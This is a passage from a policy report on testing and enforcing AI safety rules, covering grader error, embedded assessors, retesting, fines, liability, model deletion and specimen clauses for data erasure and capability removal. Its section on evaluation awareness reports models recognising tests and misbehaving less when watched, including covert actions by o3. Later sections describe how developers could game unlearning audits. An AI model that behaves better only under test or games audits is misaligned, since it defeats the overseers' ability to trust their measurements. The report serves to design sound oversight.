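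A rule can require the developer to give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the model, its filters and its settings, and can require a new test if any of them changes materially. Testers can then repeat part of the test through ordinary accounts. If they see three failures in 1,000 prompts during the official test and 15 in 1,000 through ordinary accounts, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

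A test of capability removal requires examining a model with and without safeguards. OpenAI says outside testers in hacking and biology have examined its models in both conditions.

### When graders make mistakes

Someone has to decide whether each answer is a failure, and the errors can be larger than the limit. If the true failure rate is $p$, the grader misses a share $m$ of the failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the acceptable answers, the measured rate will be about

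$$(1-m)p + f(1-p).$$

Suppose the test misses 2% of real failures ($m$) and wrongly marks 2% of passes as failures ($f$). A system that never fails then appears to fail 2% of the time, which is twice a 1% limit. A system exactly at the limit appears to fail 2.96% of the time, and two thirds of its reported failures are mistakes. If the developer has to prove compliance using 1,000 prompts, which allows at most four failures, even a perfect system has less than one chance in 50,000 of passing.

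Subtracting the 2% solves the problem only if the tester knows that figure precisely. If the grader wrongly flags 10 of 500 answers known to be harmless, its true error rate could be from about 1% to 3.6%, a range wider than the limit.

It is better to have people recheck every flagged answer, which in this example means only 20 or 30 out of 1,000. To estimate how many failures the grader misses, the tester can mix in answers already known to be failures. If the tester adds 100 and the grader catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 3% of failures, provided the added answers resemble the failures in the real test. The rule should also define borderline cases, because two people who share a misunderstanding will make the same mistakes.

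### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Anthropic reported in its system card (safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations in one automated audit. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

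If a model recognises that it is being tested, a safety measure can look more effective than it is. In 2025 the evaluator Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that special training had cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that the model misbehaved less when it believed it was in a test, so they couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement. o3 is now old, and newer models may well recognise tests more often. In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* still listed models' awareness of being tested as one of three main reasons why testing only a finished model isn't enough.

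A compliance test can greatly understate a model's failure rate if the model recognises test prompts. If it recognises 80% of them and complies on all of those, a true failure rate of 2% will appear as 0.4%. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

A rule can require testers to build cases from real requests, with personal details removed, and to report how well the model can tell them from ordinary traffic. Testers should also have access to the model's written reasoning and, where possible, its internal signals, so that they can compare failure rates between cases where the model shows signs of recognising a test and cases where it doesn't. Suppose a model fails none of 300 cases it appears to recognise and 14 of the other 700. Its failure rate on those 700 is 2%, which is more relevant to ordinary users than the overall rate of 1.4%. The rule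 should not treat the absence of such signs as evidence that a test was realistic, because a model may recognise a test without showing it, and a developer might train it not to mention its suspicions.

### Who does the testing

| Tester | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the system and can test throughout development | Gains from a pass |
| Paid third party | Brings its own methods and expertise | Usually depends on the developer for work and access |
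| Public body | Doesn't depend on the developer for income | May lack staff, access or power to act |
| Embedded staff | Can examine records and procedures inside the company | The company may restrict or end their access |

Developers should test their own systems, because they can find and fix problems early. But their results shouldn't be enough for approval when a false pass could cause serious harm.

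Under OpenAI's 2025 terms for third-party testers, payment never depended on the result, and testers could decline it. But testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, and their contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. The hope of being hired again also gives testers a reason to be lenient, as it does for the assessors in the FRONTIER Act.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut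 their pollution. An AI regulator could likewise assign testers itself and pay them from a fee charged to developers.

A public body doesn't depend on repeat business from the companies it tests, and it can more easily handle secrets about weapons. But AISI's experience with GPT-5.5 shows that expertise isn't enough. As Transformer points out, a company had no obligation to act on such a body's findings. The law would have to let the public body test the final version and delay its release.

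### Embedded assessors

Some tests require access that outside testers rarely get. Erasure is the clearest case, because the evidence is in training records. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

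METR has already used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access in its six-week pilot is "not comparable" to that. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control, but OpenAI approves its embedded staff, decides on requests for further access and can ask for redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can disclose which access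 requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

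In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to staff whom the company hasn't approved in advance.

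Embedded staff may also become too close to the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, and that METR's social ties to AI companies would disqualify many of its employees under the rules for financial auditors. METR disclosed these ties. A statute could address these objections by guaranteeing access, rotating assessors and making them wait before they can work for the company.

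### What can stay confidential

Developers have good reasons to keep some test evidence secret. A published jailbreak can help criminals, and published questions become useless for later tests. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a working attack, but the rule should limit its length and require testers to tell the regulator about the problem immediately.

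Commercial secrecy is harder to assess. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. Withholding it would protect Anthropic's business, but could also serve the public if faster development elsewhere is dangerous.

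A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the unredacted report but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". METR could at least disclose that the redactions were extensive and describe how they affected its report, so readers know they are relying on its judgment.

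A compliance test needs much less secrecy than an investigation of how a company does research. The number of trials and failures, the test population, the hours spent searching, the grader's error rate and the version tested reveal almost nothing about how to build a model. The rule should require the developer to publish all of these. The regulator should receive the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality and settle disputes over redactions itself.

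## Enforcing the rule after the test is passed

A pass covers one version of a system and the attacks and users that the testers knew about. All of these can change within weeks, so the rule has to specify when an approval must be reopened and what happens if the system then fails or harms someone.

### What should reopen an approval

Authorities keep testing cars after sale, and some privacy experts put an expiry date on their certificates. An AI approval could likewise expire after a year, but some events should trigger a new review sooner.

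The most common reason to retest a system is a model update. Some services change every week, and a full test each time would be expensive. Even a good system would eventually fail one by chance. For a small update, testers can give the old and new versions the same prompts and count only those on which the verdicts differ. Suppose the new version fails 12 prompts that the old one passed, and passes 2 that the old one failed. If the update had made no difference overall, a split that bad would occur less than 1% of the time, so the regulator should order a full test.

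The regulator shouldn't reopen an approval for every new attack, because the limit already allows some failures. It should reopen one if it can reproduce the attack on the approved version and the attack either pushes the failure rate over the limit or takes less effort than the rule's minimum. A finding that experts need 100 hours to discover a jailbreak no longer describes the risk once someone publishes one that anyone can copy in a minute.

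In June 2026 a new attack interrupted a release, although no AI statute set out how that should work. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from it and a related model, citing a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass.

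A rule should require a fresh search for bypasses before a system returns to service, because blocking one bypass doesn't show that the next will be hard to find. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None fully specified when operation may resume.

A new use can increase the harm a system causes even if the system stays the same. Suppose an image tool moves from a design program to a messaging app, and the share of requests for forbidden images rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The same number of total requests then produces ten times as many failures, though the failure rate on forbidden requests hasn't changed. Connecting a model to a web browser or laboratory equipment also changes the kind of harm a failure can cause, and the old test cases won't cover that.

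Reports of actual harm should also count toward reopening an approval. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent subpoenas to two developers, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. A rule that reopens approvals automatically needs a threshold for harm reports, although an investigation like the FTC's can begin without one.

### Bad luck or a breach

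Suppose an image service receives 5 million requests for forbidden images a year and its limit is 0.01%, which allows 500 failures. If 2% of those images lead to a report from the person shown, a service exactly at its limit should generate 10 reports a year. If the reports are independent, the probability of exactly $k$ of them follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events:

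$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!},$$

where $\lambda$ is the expected number. Adding up these probabilities shows how surprising a given count is.

| Reports in a year | Chance of at least this many at the limit | Chance at twice the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 99.5% |
| 13 | 21% | 96% |
| 16 | 4.9% | 84% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 53% |

A service at its limit could easily get 13 reports through bad luck. If the regulator reopens the approval at 16 reports, that service has about a 5% chance of being retested unnecessarily, and a service at twice its limit has an 84% chance of being retested.

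The period over which reports are counted matters as much as the threshold. Receiving three or more reports in one month also has about a 5% chance for a service at its limit, but if the regulator reopened approval after any such month, that service would have a nearly 50% chance of having its approval reopened within a year. The same problem arises when a regulator monitors many services, since among 40 at their limits, about two would reach 16 reports by chance each year.

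The calculation also depends on the 2%, which nobody knows precisely. If news coverage prompts twice as many victims to report, the expected count doubles to 20 without any change in the system. One abuser who makes a dozen images of the same person can also inflate the count, so the regulator should count separate abusers or victims. Because of these uncertainties, a high count justifies a new test but not a fine.

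### How large a fine has to be

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the fine $F$, multiplied by the chance $d$ of having to pay it, exceeds the gain $G$ from breaking the rule:

$$F \times d > G.$$

If a developer saves €10 million by skipping erasure and has a 5% chance of being fined, the fine must exceed €200 million for the expected penalty to outweigh the saving. The chance of a fine is 5% if, for example, the regulator inspects one developer in four, the test catches 80% of breaches, and a quarter of the breaches caught end in a fine.

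Legal maximum fines may be too low to deter violations. The EU's ban on nudification apps allows a fine of up to €35 million for a company whose turnover is below €500 million. To deter such a company from breaking the ban for a €10 million gain, the authorities would need at least a 29% chance of catching and fining it. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.3% of investigations by EU privacy regulators from 2018 to 2023 led to fines. Some of those investigations presumably found no breach, so a real offender's chance of being fined is higher, but 29% would still be a big increase.

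False fails weaken deterrence because a company that may be fined anyway has less reason to comply. If a compliant developer has a probability $e$ of a wrongful fine, the condition becomes

$$F \times (d-e) > G.$$

If $e$ is 1%, the €200 million fine has to rise to €250 million, and the compliant developer faces an expected loss of €2.5 million. Better detection is usually fairer than a larger fine. A start-up with €5 million in the bank can't pay €200 million, so the threat of losing its approval may deter it more.

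### Auditing erasure as a game

Lin and colleagues examine how many inspections a regulator should carry out when a developer adjusts its behaviour to the risk of getting caught. In their model, the developer chooses $\varepsilon$, the bound in certified unlearning. A low $\varepsilon$ means thorough erasure but a less accurate model, and the loss of accuracy grows with the square of the share of training data that people want erased. The auditor chooses the number of tests $m$, and one failed test is enough for a fine and an order to unlearn properly. Ignoring false alarms, the chance of detection is

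$$1-e^{-m\varepsilon}.$$

The auditor pays for each test and counts fines as income. If a fine is worth 20 times the cost of one test, the model gives these results:

| Developer's $\varepsilon$ | Most profitable average number of tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.14 | 7.4 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

When more people request deletion, thorough erasure reduces the model's accuracy more, so the developer raises $\varepsilon$ and erases less thoroughly. At first the auditor responds with more tests. Eventually the erasure becomes so poor that each test is very likely to detect it, and the auditor can save money by running fewer. In the paper's simulation, the number of tests starts to fall once people want about 4% of the training data erased, and only if fines are high enough. Running fewer tests may be efficient for the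 auditor, but the outcome is bad for the people who asked for erasure, because their data remain more detectable.

Lin and colleagues also compare keeping the number of tests secret with announcing it. If the auditor keeps the number secret, it can't influence the developer's choice and maximises fines minus costs. An auditor that announces the number first can take the developer's reaction into account. Announcing can't leave the auditor worse off, because it could announce the number it would have chosen secretly and the developer would react in the same way. In the simulation, announcing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563% and the developer's by up to 41%.

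A higher payoff for the auditor doesn't necessarily mean better erasure. If the auditor gives enough weight to fine income relative to compliance, it announces fewer tests and the developer erases less thoroughly. A legislature can reduce this incentive by sending fines to the treasury instead of the regulator. The argument covers only how much testing to announce, and the test questions should still be secret.

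Several assumptions limit how widely these results apply. The model gives the auditor the most powerful test that the certificate permits, so a single test is certain to catch a developer that ignores a request completely. For large language models, many membership tests barely beat guessing, and the auditor might catch nobody. The model also has no level of compliance that protects a developer from fines. In the table above, a developer that meets the level the auditor would order, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the simulation, is still fined half the time. Real tests also produce false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one of seven independent tests would wrongly flag a perfect erasure 30% of the time.

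The simulation used a 7,850-parameter model trained on 1,000 examples to recognise handwritten digits. Lin and colleagues also point out that China has reduced required audits while EU countries have increased them, as their theory would predict. But they expect China to have many deletion requests without measuring how many, and the two jurisdictions could differ for many other reasons. The most useful lesson for a rule-writer is that developers respond to the inspection policy, so a regulator shouldn't set it by looking only at past violations.

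### Statistical evidence in court

In an ordinary civil case, a court decides whether a claim is more likely true than not. A significance test at 95% confidence is instead based on how often a compliant system would produce such data.

Suppose the image service is either at its limit, with 10 expected reports, or at twice its limit, with 20. Fifteen reports aren't statistically significant, since a service at the limit would produce at least that many 8% of the time. But 15 reports are about 1.5 times as likely at twice the limit as at the limit. If the two possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of a breach is now about 60%, enough for a civil claim. Conversely, 16 reports are significant, but if only one service in ten breaks the limit, the probability that this one does is about 25%.

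Investors sued Matrixx, the maker of the cold remedy Zicam, for failing to disclose reports that users had lost their sense of smell. On 22 March 2011 the US Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that failing to disclose such reports can be securities fraud even if their number isn't statistically significant (SCOTUSblog, *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*). The law firm Pillsbury explains that the court ruled this way partly because medical experts and the FDA act on evidence other than statistical significance. But investors need "something more" than the mere existence of reports.

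The *Matrixx* decision was about what a reasonable investor would want to know, so it didn't establish that Zicam injured anyone. Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* criticises the court for not clearly distinguishing causation from statistical significance. For AI, the case supports requiring developers to disclose incidents before there are enough to be statistically significant, but it gives much weaker support for fining developers on the same evidence.

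An individual's claim also depends on facts that a group rate can't provide. When a Zicam user sued over an injury, the evidence included an independent medical examination and how far into the nose the user had put the gel, according to a 2008 document from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee. Someone suing over an AI-generated image would similarly have to show which system made it.

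Proving that the provider's breach caused the harm can be even harder. Suppose a service is allowed to fail at most 0.01% of the time but fails 0.015% of the time. One third of its forbidden images are due to the breach, so each victim has a one in three chance that the breach caused theirs. If every victim had to show that the breach probably caused their image, all of them would lose. The diesel claimants in London had a related difficulty proving what one device had done.

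### When a system that passed harms someone

The hardest case is when a system that passed an honest test outputs someone's image or private data, because the victim never agreed to the failures that the limit allows.

A legislature could make the pass a full defence. Developers would have legal certainty and a strong reason to take the test. But if a service at its limit produces 500 images a year and each does €20,000 of harm, the victims would bear €10 million of harm a year. They would also bear the additional harm from services that passed the test despite exceeding the limit.

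The US Supreme Court has treated FDA approval differently for medical devices and drugs. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that FDA's full approval of a device blocks most claims under state law about the device's safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it upheld an award to a patient who had lost an arm after a drug injection, although FDA had approved the drug's warning label. The rulings differed largely because the device statute expressly displaces state requirements. An AI statute should therefore specify the legal effect of passing the test instead of leaving courts to infer it.

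A rebuttable presumption is less drastic. The court would assume that the developer had taken adequate care unless the victim showed, for example, that the developer had changed the system after the test or had ignored a known attack. But the victim can't see the developer's records, so the presumption would be fair only if the victim could obtain the test report, the version history and earlier complaints.

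If the provider is liable regardless of compliance, the victim has to show only that the system produced the forbidden output and that the output caused harm. The provider can treat compensation as a business expense, insure against it and try to recover it from the user who made the request. The provider also chose to offer the service and earns money from it, while the victim may have had no contact with it. That is a reason to make the provider pay, even though a small provider might reasonably object that it did everything the law asked and that the user was the real wrongdoer.

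This liability also gives providers a reason to keep reducing violations once they are below the limit, but the incentive is weaker when few victims sue. If only 2% of victims find their images and sue, the provider pays €200,000 a year for €10 million of harm. To strengthen the incentive, a rule could require providers to mark generated images so that people can trace them, and set a minimum payment for each violation.

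It seems right to hold developers liable for intimate images even if their model passed the test, because the harm is serious and the output itself shows the violation. Erasure cases are less clear, since a model may infer a true fact about someone from other people's data. A presumption in favour of a developer with good records would suit those cases, but it should no longer apply if the model recites a long passage that appeared only in the erased record. For dangerous capabilities, passing the test shouldn't be a defence either, but liability is less effective there because no developer could pay for a catastrophe.

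### From output filters to deleting the model

Compensation doesn't prevent the next failure, so a regulator or court also needs ways to change the system. The cheapest ways usually leave the most doubt about whether the change worked.

| Remedy | Main cost | How certain is the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault and retest | Engineering and testing | As certain as the new test |
| Output filter | Fairly low, but it blocks some harmless answers | Low if users can bypass it or run the model without it |
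| Unlearning | Computing, and some loss of quality | Moderate, unless the developer has a tight certificate |
| Retraining without the data | Up to the cost of the original training | High, if the developer finds every copy of the data |
| Deleting the model | The model and the products that rely on it | High, if every copy and derived model goes |

A filter is often the right thing to order first because it can start within days, but it may create a legal conflict in the US. In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy under which companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" their models' outputs to satisfy certain state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A statute that requires a filter should also require the provider to tell users about it.

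A model may still need a filter after unlearning. Marino and colleagues note that a model can generalise, so removing the influence of particular copyrighted works can't guarantee that its output won't infringe. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) proposes remedies between unlearning and destruction. If the unlawful material affected only certain components of a model, a court could order the developer to disable those components while it rebuilds them. If banning the model would be disproportionate, the court could order a continuing royalty. A royalty can compensate a songwriter but would be a poor remedy for someone who wants their medical history removed.

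The FTC has gone further and ordered companies to delete algorithms, first in its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected Facebook users' data. Margot Kaminski's 2025 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, lists later orders against Everalbum, Weight Watchers, Ring, Edmodo, Rite Aid and Avast. The proposed deletion order against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used face recognition, covered customers' photos and videos and any models or algorithms "derived in whole or in part" from them, as quoted by the law firm Mintz (2024).

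Supporters argue that deleting only the source data lets a company keep what it gained. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement during training, points out that breaking the law is rational if the expected penalty is less than the price of a licence. However, taking away the gain adds little deterrence when detection is rare. In the earlier example, taking the €10 million gain from developers who get caught would reduce the necessary fine only from €200 million to €190 million.

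Deletion orders are also less certain than they look, because the FTC relies heavily on what companies report. According to the law firm Weil (2021), Everalbum closed its photo app in August 2020, before the FTC announced its case, but the business continued as Paravision. Paravision then wrote its own compliance report. A stronger order would let an inspector search the company's storage and check whether later models started from the deleted one.

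The remedy can come years late. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. The FTC opened an investigation in 2019 and settled with OkCupid in March 2026. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai then said it had deleted 3 million photos and the models trained on them. Clarifai didn't answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. The FTC had no power to impose a fine for the alleged violations.

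The main objection to deletion is that its cost may be unrelated to the harm. *Ordering Model Deletion* (Wilf-Townsend, 2024) argues that deletion would probably be disproportionate in cases such as the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. As Kaminski explains, Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, since a little unlawful data can lead to the deletion of a whole model. Wilf-Townsend wants courts to consider how much of the model's value came from that data, how culpable the company was, what hardship deletion would cause and whether filtering or unlearning would be enough. Kaminski objects that working out the data's share of the value could be so difficult that deletion would lose one of its main advantages, which is that nobody has to put a price on the harm.

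Kaminski also reviews an article by Christina Lee, who distinguishes deleting a model because of unlawful training data from deleting it because it is harmful to use. Lee compares the second kind of deletion to a product recall, which doesn't require proof of wrongdoing and can start with warnings or repairs. A recall suits a system that fails a retest for dangerous capabilities, even if its developer obtained all the data lawfully.

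US political support for deletion has weakened. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people view such deletions as "the more extreme measures". The FTC has also reopened and cancelled a 2024 order against the AI writing company Rytr, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025). A legislature that wants to keep deletion available should write it into the statute, with conditions for its use.

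Those conditions should protect companies that built products on the model without knowing of any violation. Lee warns that deleting a model can hurt these companies more than it hurts the wrongdoer. If the model isn't immediately dangerous, a court could immediately bar the developer from taking new customers and give existing ones a few months to switch. If the model can help someone make a weapon, the developer should shut it down immediately and compensate the customers.

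## Specimen rules for erasure, capability removal and content exclusion

The three clauses below are illustrations written for this report, not existing law. A legislature would have to debate every number in them. Objections follow each clause, with amendments where an objection is sound.

### Erasure

> **Specimen clause 1 (illustration, not existing law)**
>
> 1. A developer that must erase personal data from a model must record which copies of the data it found, what it did to the model and which version resulted. It must deposit a digital fingerprint of that version with the regulator.
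> 2. Before training, the developer must set aside a random sample of records from each source, called comparison records, and never use them.
> 3. A tester appointed by the regulator must apply the same detection test to at least 2,000 erased records and 2,000 comparison records from the same sources, with no more than one record per person. The test must flag records that the model predicts unusually well or unusually badly. If fewer than 2,000 people have asked for erasure, the tester must add enough other training records to reach 2,000, and the developer must erase these from a copy of the model.
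> 4. The developer must show, with 95% confidence, that the share of erased records flagged exceeds the share of comparison records flagged by no more than 3 percentage points.
> 5. The result counts only if, before erasure, the share of the erased records flagged was at least 10 percentage points higher than the share of comparison records flagged, and if the two shares differ by less than 2 points in small models trained without the erased records.
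> 6. The developer must repeat the test after any update built on an earlier version, after finding another copy of the data, and when the regulator approves a better test.
> 7. If the model fails, the developer must retrain it without the data or withdraw it within six months. If the result is inconclusive, the developer may pay for one larger test and must filter the data out of the model's answers in the meantime.

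A poor choice of comparison records can make even perfect erasure look like a failure. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned small language models on two collections of text, then repeated the fine-tuning without selected records. They used a common membership test, where a score of 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish the omitted records from unused ones. For the retrained models, the test scored 0.47 on abstracts of scientific papers but 0.12 and 0.26 on books, although these models had never been fine-tuned on the omitted records. When the researchers compared the omitted book records with unused books from the same pool, the 0.26 rose to 0.52.

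Random selection doesn't remove this problem entirely, because people who ask for erasure may have unusual records. The small retrained models in subsection 5 show whether the test would flag those records anyway.

Suppose a company has trained a large model partly on customers' letters, and 2,000 customers validly ask for erasure. Retraining would cost $50 million, so the company uses unlearning and trains five small models without the letters. In the small models, the test flags 5.3% of the erased letters and 5.0% of the comparison letters, so the comparison is fair. In the original large model, it flagged 22% and 5%, so it could detect the letters. The tester now applies it to the unlearned model. If the test flags shares $p_e$ and $p_c$ of the two groups, with $n$ letters in each, the confidence interval for the gap is about

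$$p_e - p_c \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_e(1-p_e)+p_c(1-p_c)}{n}}.$$

| Erased letters flagged | Comparison letters flagged | Gap in percentage points | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 of 2,000 | 100 of 2,000 | 0.5 | −0.7 to 1.7 | Pass |
| 150 of 2,000 | 100 of 2,000 | 2.5 | 1.2 to 3.8 | Inconclusive |
| 220 of 2,000 | 100 of 2,000 | 6.0 | 4.6 to 7.4 | Fail |

The developer has to get the whole interval inside the margin, as in the test for generic drugs. If the gap in the second row stayed at 2.5 points, the developer would need about 12,700 letters in each group to pass. It would probably do better to make the model unlearn the letters more thoroughly.

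The company can't run the whole test on small models, because detection doesn't change steadily with model size. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used the same scale in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* and trained 128 comparison models for each attack. The attack scored 0.70 on a model with 85 million parameters but 0.55 on models with about 500 million and one billion. For a company that can't retrain even small models, *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) proposes splitting the erased records in half and checking whether the model's outputs on the two halves are statistically dependent. That might be a useful extra check, but the clause doesn't rely on it.

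**The developer** will object that the clause is impossible to meet. If the test's results follow bell curves, a score of 0.55 means that a test with 5% false alarms detects only about 7% of the training records. The gap between those rates is only about 2 percentage points before any erasure, so the developer can't meet subsection 5. Unlearning also doesn't work reliably where detection is easier. Gulati and Wunder tested three unlearning methods on the collection where their test was valid, and no version of any method removed the traces while leaving the rest of the model largely intact.

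The clause should stay as written for fine-tuned models, because the developer can repeat the fine-tuning without the data at modest cost, but it needs an amendment for models trained from scratch.

> *Amendment.* If no available test meets subsection 5, the developer must begin its next full training run within 12 months, leave the data out of that run, and filter answers until the new model replaces the old one. A developer may instead submit a certificate with $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.4 and a negligible $\delta$, if it shows that the certificate's assumptions hold for the model.

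*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) shows why the last condition matters. The researchers tested a method whose proof assumes a simple, bowl-shaped training error on an image-recognition network that breaks this assumption. They found with 95% confidence that $\varepsilon$ was at least 142.5, so the certificate was worthless. Two methods with valid proofs passed, but one passed even with its $\varepsilon$ set as high as 100,000, a value too large to guarantee anything.

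A developer may also fear failing the test after retraining properly. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) shows that a sensitive comparison of two models can reject a valid retraining only because it used different settings. The clause mostly avoids this problem by comparing two groups of records in the same model, since new settings should affect both groups alike.

A result for 2,000 records doesn't prove anything about the record of any one person who asked for erasure, but an individual test would often mislead that person. Hayes and colleagues found that the result for a single record can change with the random order of training. Gulati and Wunder calculated that if a model's developer had deleted one record for every 100 it kept, only 37% to 79% of the alarms from their two best detectors would point to a deleted record.

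Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, argue that the provider still owes the person evidence.

> *Amendment.* The developer must tell each person which records it found, what it did with them, which version of the model it produced and the result of the group test. If the model reproduces a passage that appeared only in the person's data, the erasure has failed, regardless of the group test result.

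**An enforcement officer** would worry that developers will train models to pass the test. The method that Tiwary and colleagues propose shows how they could. Its first stage trains the model directly on the statistic that the provider's audit measures. In its second stage, the original model, which still carries the data, drafts every answer, and software rejects drafts that the audit would flag. The system scores about as well as a retrained model on evidence of deletion and resistance to leaks, even though the original model is still running. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) finds that several checks of a model's output can indicate erasure while the computation that produced the knowledge remains intact.

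> *Amendment.* The tester must keep the choice of test secret until the developer has deposited the fingerprint, and must include a test of the model's internal signals. The developer must stop using every earlier version that carries the data, including as a component of another system.

### Capability removal

> **Specimen clause 2 (illustration, not existing law)**
>
> 1. The regulator must publish a list of dangerous tasks and describe the training material that teaches each one.
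> 2. For each task, a public testing body must give the model at least 1,000 secret problems, with refusal training and filters removed. The problems must require several steps, and the model may use any public document that a user could find.
> 3. The developer must show, with 99% confidence, that the model solves at most 15% of the problems, and at most 5 percentage points more than a reference model of the same size trained without the listed material.
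> 4. Testers must then spend at least 470 expert hours trying to raise the score above 15% by any means available to users. If they succeed, the model fails.
> 5. Before publishing the weights, the developer must also show that restoring the capability takes at least 90% as much further training as teaching it to the reference model. The model must meet this minimum in each of seven separate runs.
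> 6. The testing body must repeat the test after further training, after the developer connects the model to new tools, and when anyone demonstrates an easier way to restore the capability.
> 7. The developer may not release a model that fails or whose result is inconclusive, and must suspend any such model already in service. The regulator's experts may tighten these limits but not relax them.

Suppose the tested model solves 60 of 1,000 problems and the reference model solves 45. The observed gap is 1.5 points, and the true gap is below about 3.8 points with 99% confidence, so the model meets the 5-point margin. If the tested model solved 80, the true gap could be as large as 6 points at the same confidence level, and the developer couldn't release the model. The rule also sets a fixed limit of 15% in case the reference model is itself dangerous.

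The numbers of hours and runs also follow from the 99% confidence level. If testers found a method once every 100 hours on average, they would have less than a 1% chance of finding none in 470 hours. If restoring the capability took less than the minimum in at least half of all possible runs, the chance that all seven runs would take longer would be at most $1/2^7$, or 0.8%.

Developers may be able to exceed the 90% minimum. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text but regularly interrupted the training with steps that made the models worse at predicting medical text, again used as a harmless stand-in. An attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to bring a one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one. If this works for large models and dangerous subjects, the regulator's experts should raise the minimum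 well above 100%.

**A developer** would point out that training a full-size reference model doubles the cost of training. If the developer left the listed material out from the beginning, its own model is in effect the reference, and only the fixed limit and the search matter. A developer that used unlearning does need a separate reference model for comparison, but that model could be smaller.

> *Amendment.* The developer may make the comparisons in subsections 3 and 5 with two smaller models, one treated with its removal method and one trained without the material. The full-size model must still meet the 15% limit and withstand the search.

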